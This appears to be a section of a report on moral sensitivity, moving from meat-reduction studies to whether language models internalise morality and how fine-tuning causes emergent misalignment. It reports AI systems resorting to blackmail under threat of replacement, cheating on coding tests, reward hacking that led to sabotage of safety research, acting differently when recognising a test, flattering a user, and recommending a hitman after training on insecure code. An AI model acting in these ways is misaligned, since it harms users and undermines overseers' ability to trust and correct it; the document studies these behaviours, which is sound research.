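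How long such changes last is uncertain. In the first study, the effect did not appear to fade over several weeks. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Andrew Jalil and others with 215 economics students, some of whom learned about meat's effects on the climate and health. The share of their meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to about its old level by the end of the academic year. A longer analysis of more than 100,000 meals, again after teaching about meat and climate change, found a drop of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal over three years.

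Efforts to persuade the general public have had less success. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, randomly assigned American adults to watch either a 20-minute documentary on the harms of eating meat or a motivational speech, then questioned them twelve days later in a seemingly unrelated survey. Even where people's intentions changed a great deal, their behaviour did not. Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn't Easy* describes a meta-analysis in which attempts to reduce consumption of all animal products had an average effect of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticises that analysis for leaving out small studies and guessing at many effect sizes, so the exact figure is doubtful.

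None of this tests Aristotle's theory that people have to practise to become virtuous, because the students were listening to arguments. The second Riverside study came closest, by inviting students at the end of class to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In the later questionnaire, 33% said they had made the pledge and kept it. But every group received the invitation, so the results don't show whether keeping the pledge had any further effect. Researchers could invite only half the groups, extend the pledge to a month, and see whether those students bought less meat than the others a year later. They should also ask whether the students had come to enjoy eating that way, since Aristotle would not think that students who still did it grudgingly had become virtuous.

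## Do trained AI systems have moral sensitivity of their own, or do they imitate it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain why a lie is wrong. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, quotes the philosopher Joshua May as saying that many people prefer their ethical reasoning to that of a *New York Times* ethics column. But developers train these programs to give answers that people like, so a good answer is weak evidence of moral sensitivity. Similarly, a girl who returns borrowed toys because her father orders her to may have learned only how to please him.

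### How a language model learns to give moral answers

In the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They don't set out to teach it ethics. But the text is full of people accusing one another, apologising and making excuses, and a model can't predict such text well without learning when people do these things. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5, points out that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one.

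After this stage, a model can continue a bully's speech as readily as a priest's. Developers therefore train it further to write as one character, a helpful and honest assistant. In one method, people compare two answers, and developers train the model to give answers more like the one people prefer. In another, a model grades answers against written principles.

Anthropic's researchers compared their model's preferences before and after the further training by making it choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64. The preferences were similar overall, but the model consistently chose unsafe and misaligned activities less often afterward. Much of what the model prefers therefore seems to come from human text, while the further training adds to its aversion to harmful tasks.

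A trained model's moral responses are not innate in the sense used for children, because the model learns them from relevant examples, but they could still be its own.

### What "internalised" could mean

A model internalises everything it learns in the trivial sense that learning changes the numbers inside it. But when people say that a child has internalised a rule, they mean that she follows it when nobody is watching and minds when she breaks it.

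Haas and colleagues, including May and researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a standard for models in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter, they distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A model's training text may include the standard test questions and what experts wrote about them, so the model could imitate moral competence by repeating that text.

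Five tests ask for progressively more than a good answer:

1. The model notices the moral features of a situation without a prompt to look for them.
2. Its verdict changes when a morally relevant fact changes, and only then.
3. Something inside it represents what matters, and this representation causes its behaviour.
4. It acts on its verdict even when that is costly.
5. It feels something.

James Rest counted an emotional reaction as part of moral sensitivity, so by his definition a model that felt nothing would lack part of it even if it had all the other parts.

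### Noticing what matters

Most evaluations hardly test noticing. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, complain that researchers mainly check whether a model's judgements match people's.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to test it directly. They gave six models and members of the public 12 short scenarios from earlier research, and asked which features were morally relevant, how much each mattered and why. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models did better than the human answers at identifying the relevant features. The best, GPT-4o, had an advantage of 0.33 on the scale the researchers used, which converts to a probability of winning a comparison of

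1 / (1 + e^(−0.33)) ≈ 0.58

The advantage was therefore modest, but the researchers had picked the best of four to six human answers for each scenario, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical person gives.

In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished scenarios, removing morally loaded words and leaving in irrelevant details. Several of the models now did significantly worse than people at identifying what was morally relevant. Kilov and colleagues conclude that published scenarios make this task much easier for models by leaving out irrelevant details. Another possible explanation is that the published scenarios were in the models' training data. Because the new scenarios were both unfamiliar and cluttered, the comparison can't separate these explanations. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better.

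Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems probably reason about morality better than the median human, and suggests that doubters put their own dilemmas to the best models. This is a good test of how convincing the answers are, but an imitation of moral reasoning would also produce convincing answers.

*MoReBench* (2025) is a much larger test. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how a model reasons about 1,000 scenarios, and another language model applies them. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations and assumptions. According to the newsletter *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, models averaged 77.5% on avoiding harmful recommendations but 41.5% on integrating competing considerations.

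The lower figure is not as bad as it looks. When the researchers asked experts to write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the scenarios, two sets of these answers averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, so a short answer can be sensible and still miss many of them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes recent research as broadly pessimistic. But RIET Lab gave twelve leading models a small test of applying moral principles, and it attributes a large share of their low scores to the answer format it required and the way it framed the task.

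These tests also prompt the model to look for moral issues. Kilov and colleagues asked it to list them, and *MoReBench* presents dilemmas and asks what somebody should do. An example from Anthropic's study comes closer to unprompted noticing. In an automated test, a simulated user described a mobile game in which young players on low incomes spent heavily on chance-based features. The user asked how to maximise their engagement, but not whether this was right. In its reasoning before answering, the model described the request as concerning and listed ways the request could exploit vulnerable players. It then refused.

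One transcript can't show how often this happens, and the researchers found it by searching for strong signs of anger inside the model. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so this request may have been easy to recognise. Researchers could set a harder test by hiding the problem in a dull task, such as tidying a spreadsheet in which somebody has backdated the safety inspections, and counting how many models mention the backdating.

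### Changing one fact at a time

Researchers can find out what a verdict depends on by changing one fact and seeing whether the verdict changes. *Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb's notes for a university course, gives two cases about an infertile man whose father helps him and his wife have a child. In one, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent. The cases differ in both method and secrecy, so a model's verdicts on them could differ even if they depended on only one of the two.

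A stricter pair would use the clinic in both cases. The husband has agreed to a sperm donor. In one version he knows that the donor is his father, and in the other his wife and father hide this from him. Researchers ask a model many times whether the wife is acting wrongly. Suppose it says yes in 10% of runs when the husband knows and 90% when he doesn't. The deception has changed its verdict by

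90 − 10 = 80 percentage points

If the figures were 85% and 90%, the model would probably be reacting to the subject and hardly at all to the deception, perhaps because a father-in-law's sperm suggests incest.

The researchers should also move the clinic appointment from Monday to Tuesday, which shouldn't change the model's judgment. A third version could catch a model that has only learned to object to secrets. In this version, the husband still doesn't know who the donor is, but he asked his wife beforehand never to tell him, even if it was a relative, and she is keeping her promise. A model that condemns her as strongly as it did for deceiving him has probably missed why the secrecy mattered.

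Real models have often failed tests of this kind. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. This may not be a mistake, since many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But a second study, with 490 people, found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", while people did not. Such a model might answer "no" when asked whether a woman should tell her brother the truth, and "no" again when asked whether she should keep it from him. These answers contradict each other, so at least one can't be a response to the woman's reasons.

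Haas and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or called for a short answer. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of dilemmas about people who differed in protected attributes such as race and sex. All the models showed significant biases, but whom they favoured depended on the model and the dilemma. If the models had been responding to a moral reason for favouring somebody, we would expect them to agree more.

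May does not think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The results support his doubt about reliability, but people would also fail a test that allowed irrelevant details no effect on moral verdicts. Participants in Effron's experiments judged a misdeed less harshly merely because they had read about it before. Few people would conclude from this that the participants had no moral sensitivity. Comparing how much irrelevant and relevant details change a model's verdict is therefore more informative than checking whether an irrelevant detail changes it at all.

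### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can look inside a language model much more easily than inside a brain, because they can record and alter every number in it. For each of 171 emotions, Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt it. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions, which left a pattern of activity for that emotion, called a vector. Strengthening the vector for "guilty", for instance, pushes the model towards words such as "conscience" and "blamed".

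They also used pairs of messages that differed by a single digit. A cheerful user writes that he has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, and that all his pain is gone. He then asks for help getting more. The vector for "terrified" was more active with the larger dose. The user sounds equally happy in both messages, so the model had somehow detected the danger by combining the number with the name of the drug, rather than just matching his tone.

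That alone would show only that the model represents danger. To find out whether emotion vectors cause behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model worked. In one scenario, the model plays a company's AI assistant, which learns that an executive plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that adds up lists of numbers faster than is possible, and can cheat with a shortcut that works only on the lists in the test. The following figures show how often it resorted to blackmail or cheating:

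| Change to the model | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" weakened | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" strengthened | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" weakened | 66% | 100% |

These effects are large, and they show that the model's emotional language is sometimes connected to what causes its behaviour. When the researchers strengthened "desperate" in the coding task, the model cheated more but its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. This is a problem for tests such as *MoReBench*, which judge a model by its written reasoning, because that reasoning may leave out part of what caused the decision.

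The result most relevant to conscience is that the model blackmailed more often, and expressed few moral reservations, when the researchers weakened its vector for nervousness. Without any intervention, it usually expressed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead. Similarly, students in the 1960s experiment cheated more if a drug had dampened their bodily arousal. The model has no body, and may have learned from human stories that nervous characters have more scruples than confident ones. It would then have copied the connection from people, but the connection would still affect what it does.

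The experiments show that emotion concepts can cause or prevent bad behaviour, but not that the model refrains because it represents the act as wrong. A calm model might refrain from blackmail without recognising that blackmail is wrong. Researchers could test whether the model's sense of wrongness affects its behaviour by finding how its internal activity differs between stories about wrong acts and stories about merely unpleasant ones, then weakening that difference. If the model could still describe the harm but stopped refusing to do it, they would have separated knowing about harm from caring about it, much as psychopathy seems to.

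Anthropic studied its own model, and researchers elsewhere can't repeat the experiments on it without access to its internal numbers.

### Doing right at a cost

Some of Reeck and Ariely's participants seemed willing to pay to avoid the temptation to cheat. It is hard to give an AI model a similar test. Cheung and colleagues found that models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas about sharing and cooperation, but the models had no money to lose.

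In the blackmail scenario, the model is threatened with replacement, and the unaltered model refrained from blackmail in 78% of runs. This would be to its credit if it had something at stake and believed the scenario was real. The researchers had to use an early version of the model because the finished version recognised the test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone. The early version may also have recognised the test in some of the runs where it refrained, and those runs would tell us little about whether it has a conscience. Sofroniew and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail under similar threats.

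The coding task may better measure what a model gives up to be honest. Developers reward models for completing tasks, so admitting defeat goes against a tendency that training has strengthened. The unaltered model still admitted defeat in 70% of runs. Its honesty was therefore real in the sense that it could withstand opposing pressure, but a small increase in desperation was enough to remove it. How well such honesty survives further training is a separate question.

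Losses of this kind are sacrifices only if the model cares about what it gives up. A chess program loses its queen without minding, and a model may likewise fail a task without being worse off.

### Does the model feel anything?

Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns they found "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model experiences them. The patterns are arranged much as people arrange emotions, from unpleasant to pleasant and from quiet to intense, which is unsurprising because the model learned about emotions from people.

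The model also differs from a person in important ways. It uses the same vectors for the user's emotions, its own character's and those of people in stories. These vectors mostly track whichever emotion helps to predict the next few words. The researchers looked for a signal that would maintain a character's mood throughout a conversation but did not find a convincing one, whereas a person's guilt can last for years. But a model may not need a lasting state, since it can use the earlier text to activate the same concept again. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether the emotional computations in such a model can teach us about those in brains.

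The model's own testimony doesn't settle the matter either. When asked how it felt about the prospect of Anthropic retiring it, the model denied having personal desires or fears before the later training. After that training, it said that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The training changed the model's answer, but nobody knows whether it also changed any feelings the model may have.

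### Must a moral agent be able to suffer?

Some philosophers think that the other evidence can't amount to moral agency if a system has no feelings. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without experience. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) applies the idea to algorithms. Véliz argues that acting for moral reasons requires valuing something, and that a being that feels nothing can't value anything. She concludes that algorithms are not moral agents, however well they behave, because they are not sentient.

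*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Sparrow argues that attempts to build ethics into machines rest on a misunderstanding of what ethics is. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who sees ethics as much more personal than applying principles. A hard decision is serious partly because the person who makes it has to live with it. A doctor who wrongly turns off a patient's ventilator may feel remorse for the rest of her life, whereas a machine that recommends doing so has no life that the mistake could ruin.

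Functionalists reply that a state is mental because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it leads to. On this view, if people's suffering causes a state in a machine that stops it from doing harm and prompts it to repair harm already done, that state is concern, whatever the machine is made of. We attribute concern to one another on much the same evidence, since nobody can inspect anyone else's feelings.

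Both Véliz and the functionalists can explain psychopathy. Psychopaths often know what is wrong and yet seem to lack something essential. This could be feeling, but they also lack part of the causal role, because the thought of a victim's pain doesn't restrain them as it restrains other people. To decide between the two views, we would need a being that had the whole causal role and felt nothing. Current models are not a clear example, because their verdicts change too much with wording and their restraint weakens too much under pressure. A functionalist can therefore agree with Véliz that current models are not full moral agents, but disagree about whether better ones could be.

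Another difficulty for Véliz's argument is its claim that valuing requires feeling, since a person can value honesty for decades without feeling anything about it most of the time. She could answer that such a person can still feel something when it matters, which seems right about people. But functionalists dispute whether this ability is what makes honesty a value for them or is only how people usually come to have values.

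Bryson (2018) argues in *Patiency is not a virtue* that machine moral agency is not a fact to be discovered. Societies make both machines and ethical systems, so they can choose what place machines have in those systems. This is persuasive about responsibility. If a hospital's program allocates kidneys unfairly, a society can decide to hold the hospital or the developer to account without first solving the problem of consciousness. But society does not choose whether the program's decision would change if a patient's race did, and anybody with access to the program can find out.

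### Is a learned response an imitation?

If a model's moral answers were imitation just because it got them from human beings, as people sometimes argue, most of a child's morality would be imitation too. Even nativists accept that children learn many particular rules from adults. Huckleberry Finn's guilt is his own even though he took his standards from the people around him.

What sustains a response after the person or model has learned it matters more. If the girl is fair only while her father is watching, she is performing for him. But if she is also fair when he is out, and objects when he himself cheats at cards, her fairness no longer depends on his approval. For a model, the user is in the father's position, because training has often rewarded the model for gaining the user's approval. A revealing test would therefore be whether the model keeps a sound moral verdict when a user flatters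 it, argues badly against the verdict or shows disappointment.

Anthropic's researchers tried something similar with a factual belief. When a user claimed that his paintings predicted the future, the unaltered model politely disagreed. When the researchers strengthened the vector for "loving", the model encouraged him instead, an answer that was kinder in tone but worse for him. A model that properly separated approval from concern could disappoint a user for his own good.

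Models still learn differently from children in an important way. Before a child knows any moral rules, she can be frightened or upset when another child cries, and she can feel fear for other reasons too. In Kochanska's and Blair's theories, such feelings help her come to care about the rules. As far as anyone can tell, a model starts with no feelings for the rules to attach to. It learns the words for sympathy from the same text as the rules, and its developers supply the motive afterwards by rewarding some answers over others.

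We should therefore expect models to be better at recognizing what people consider wrong than at being averse to it, so the two need separate tests. Aversion trained by reward may turn out to function as a child's distress does, persisting in new situations and under pressure without anyone's approval. If it does, calling it an imitation will describe its origin but help little in predicting how the model will behave.

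## Can further training weaken an AI system's moral responses?

If a model gets its aversion to wrongdoing from training, more training might take it away. Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it does one job better. In 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of wrongdoing can make it behave badly in conversations about unrelated subjects, which they call emergent misalignment.

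### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the original experiment and extends it. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Every answer contained code with a security flaw, and none warned the user about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave bad answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

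In one control, the code was secure. In another, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a harmless purpose, such as teaching. Neither control made the model misbehave in the same way, so producing flawed code thousands of times was not enough to cause that misbehavior. Betley and colleagues think the intention behind the answers matters. Similarly, if the clerk's employer had asked him to file false taxi claims to test the auditors, he would have filled in the same forms without being dishonest.

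The fine-tuned model still usually refused openly harmful requests, so it hadn't lost all its moral responses. Other models, which the researchers had fine-tuned to obey such requests, did obey them but did not show the same broad misalignment. Fine-tuning can therefore damage either a model's advice or its refusal of harmful requests while leaving the other mostly intact.

### How often it happens

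The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, but weaker models hardly showed the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 models that anyone can download. They fine-tuned each model separately on secure and insecure code, compared the results, and repeated the test with a second random seed. Only two of the 12, both among the largest, became clearly more misaligned from the insecure code both times, and three others did so once.

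Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original researchers chose their eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, not 20%.

Bad advice seems to have a stronger effect than bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. But according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and some measures wrongly register a loss of ability as a change in behaviour.

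Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that became misaligned had, on average, learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before their other answers deteriorated. A developer could therefore often avoid the problem by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a smaller model that stopping early would not help. Schreiber and Goldstein saw no consistent misalignment in models of that size, which may explain the disagreement.

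### A villain's voice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They split the model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a certain kind of text, and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The most influential one responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

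One possible explanation is that models learn to imitate characters from human text, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including the imitation of villains. Because villains also say other terrible things, the model can start saying those too.

Some later work supports this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking the relevant internal directions during fine-tuning prevented the misalignment, even in a second pass through the data.

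If Wang and colleagues are right, the model has started to speak as a different character rather than become numb to wrongdoing. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training also became misaligned, so fine-tuning can't just be wearing away the moral training that developers add at the end. But there is some sign of weakening too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that in several other models, features for refusal, empathetic language and responding to a crisis became weaker, while features for manipulation and sarcasm became stronger. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with morality.

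### Bringing the good answers back

Wang and colleagues trained the model they had fine-tuned on insecure code on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%, but the model trained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code. The researchers suggest that training on a different topic mostly suppresses the spread of misalignment, while training on the original topic comes closer to undoing the change.

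Training on 150 pieces of code seems unlikely to teach a model from scratch what to say about an unhappy marriage. The model could probably still give good answers after the fine-tuning, but had stopped giving them.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about how quick the reversal is. They trained a smaller model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to correct it, and a second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues used a different model and different data, so their result may still hold, but other researchers should repeat it with answers of equal length.

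### Learning to cheat

A model that earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests may learn to make the tests pass without doing the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the instructions during training described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

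In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated both parts of this with a different model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was rewarded, and hinted at ways to cheat. Afterwards they tested whether it would, for instance, frame a colleague for breaking the law. Misbehaviour rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. When they told the model in its instructions that cheating was fine in this case, it misbehaved about as little as one that had never learned to cheat.

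Learning to cheat doesn't reliably lead to wider misalignment, though. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used other models at the UK's AI Security Institute. These models consistently learned to cheat but only sometimes became misaligned. The study found no benefit from giving models permission to cheat, but a benefit would have been hard to detect because misalignment rates were low and margins of error were wide. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports no misaligned behaviour at all, but the model in that experiment rarely managed to cheat.

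Permission can mean that an act isn't wrong in the first place, so it doesn't work like one of Bandura's excuses. Jose and Stastny also tested something closer to an excuse. Before the model had done any cheating, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to defend cheating, even when they argued with it. Yet when it then learned to cheat without permission in its instructions, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated beliefs about an act are therefore a poor guide to how practising the act will change it.

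### Hidden misbehaviour

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that apparently repaired models can still misbehave when a question resembles their training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions that resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good answers | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
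| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a harmless purpose | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good answers | near 0% | 0.41% |

The third row qualifies the original control, because a harmless purpose did not protect GPT-4.1 completely. It protected GPT-4o much better, with a rate of 0.3%. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) likewise reports that models trained with a prompt that explains away the bad behaviour still learn it but rarely show it.

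The last row is the most encouraging, but low rates are easy to miss. If 0.41% of answers are bad, the chance that 100 answers will all look fine is

0.9959¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. So good training may suppress bad behaviour without erasing it, just as bad training seems to suppress good behaviour. The model may keep both characters, with training changing which one answers.

### How this differs from habituation

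Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, making the model more likely to do the wrong thing itself. This is closer to the practice Aristotle thought forms character than to reading the same headline 16 times.

Reading about wrongdoing during a conversation does not change a model's weights, so any effect ends with the conversation. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which examples of bad medical or security advice within a conversation made 2 to 17% of answers misaligned, though examples of insecure code had no effect. During training, exposure and practice are harder to separate, because a model learns from a document by getting better at producing it. Training on the documents in Jose and Stastny's experiment made the model somewhat worse on one test before it had learned to cheat.

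Emergent misalignment also spreads much further than habituation usually does, since GPT-4o recommended murder after being trained on insecure code. But the spread is sometimes narrower. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes for poisonous fish dishes mixed with harmless recipes for other food, it gave bad answers to some questions about the sea or fishing but none to the ordinary versions of those questions. This narrower spread is more like habituation, while the broader spread is more like the way an excuse spreads.

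The comparison with habituation fails on recovery. A habituated response can return after a rest, but a model's weights don't change until somebody trains it again. A misaligned model left unused for ten years would be just as misaligned at the end, but that wouldn't show that its good responses were permanently lost. Training it on good examples isn't an equivalent test either, because spontaneous recovery requires no teaching.

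The alternating training that Rao and colleagues used could test whether models, like habituated animals, change faster in each new round. But they did not establish whether misaligning the model took fewer examples the second time than the first.

### Would people pass the same test?

A model may have internalised a moral response even if 6,000 examples can remove it. If a conscience counted as internalised only when nothing could override it, many people would never have had one. At one false expense claim a day, the clerk would take more than 16 years to make 6,000. If he had become a worse person by the end, few people would conclude that he had never had a conscience. A conscience can also be overridden within a day, as at Józefów, where most of the policemen who started shooting carried on until the victims were dead.

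However, the clerk and the policemen had choices that the model lacked. Some policemen asked to stop, and a clerk who feels guilty can give up cheating. A model can't quit its training, which changes it whether or not it would have objected. In this respect, fine-tuning is more like a brain injury than a bad habit, and an adult's callousness after a brain injury doesn't show that their earlier kindness was only imitation. Unlike an injury, though, fine-tuning works through examples of bad conduct.

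A fairer test is how far the damage spreads to other kinds of wrongdoing. Someone who has internalised a concern for other people might learn to cheat on expenses and still be appalled by the idea of hiring a hitman. GPT-4o did badly on this test, though most of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models showed no consistent spread. People may do better than GPT-4o, since Reeck and Ariely's continuous cheaters still judged stealing paper from work to be about as wrong as other participants did. But they had cheated for less than an hour, and nobody has tested people after anything like 6,000 examples.

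Researchers could test whether the fine-tuning also changed the model's judgement by asking it to assess its own advice. They could put the same questions to an exact copy saved before the training, a comparison that isn't possible with people. If the misaligned model condemned its suggestion of a hitman as firmly as the copy did, it would resemble Aristotle's weak-willed person, whose judgement survives his bad conduct. If it judged the suggestion acceptable, the training would have changed its judgement too. Researchers should ask in several ways, including with questions that look like the training data, because the model might answer those differently.
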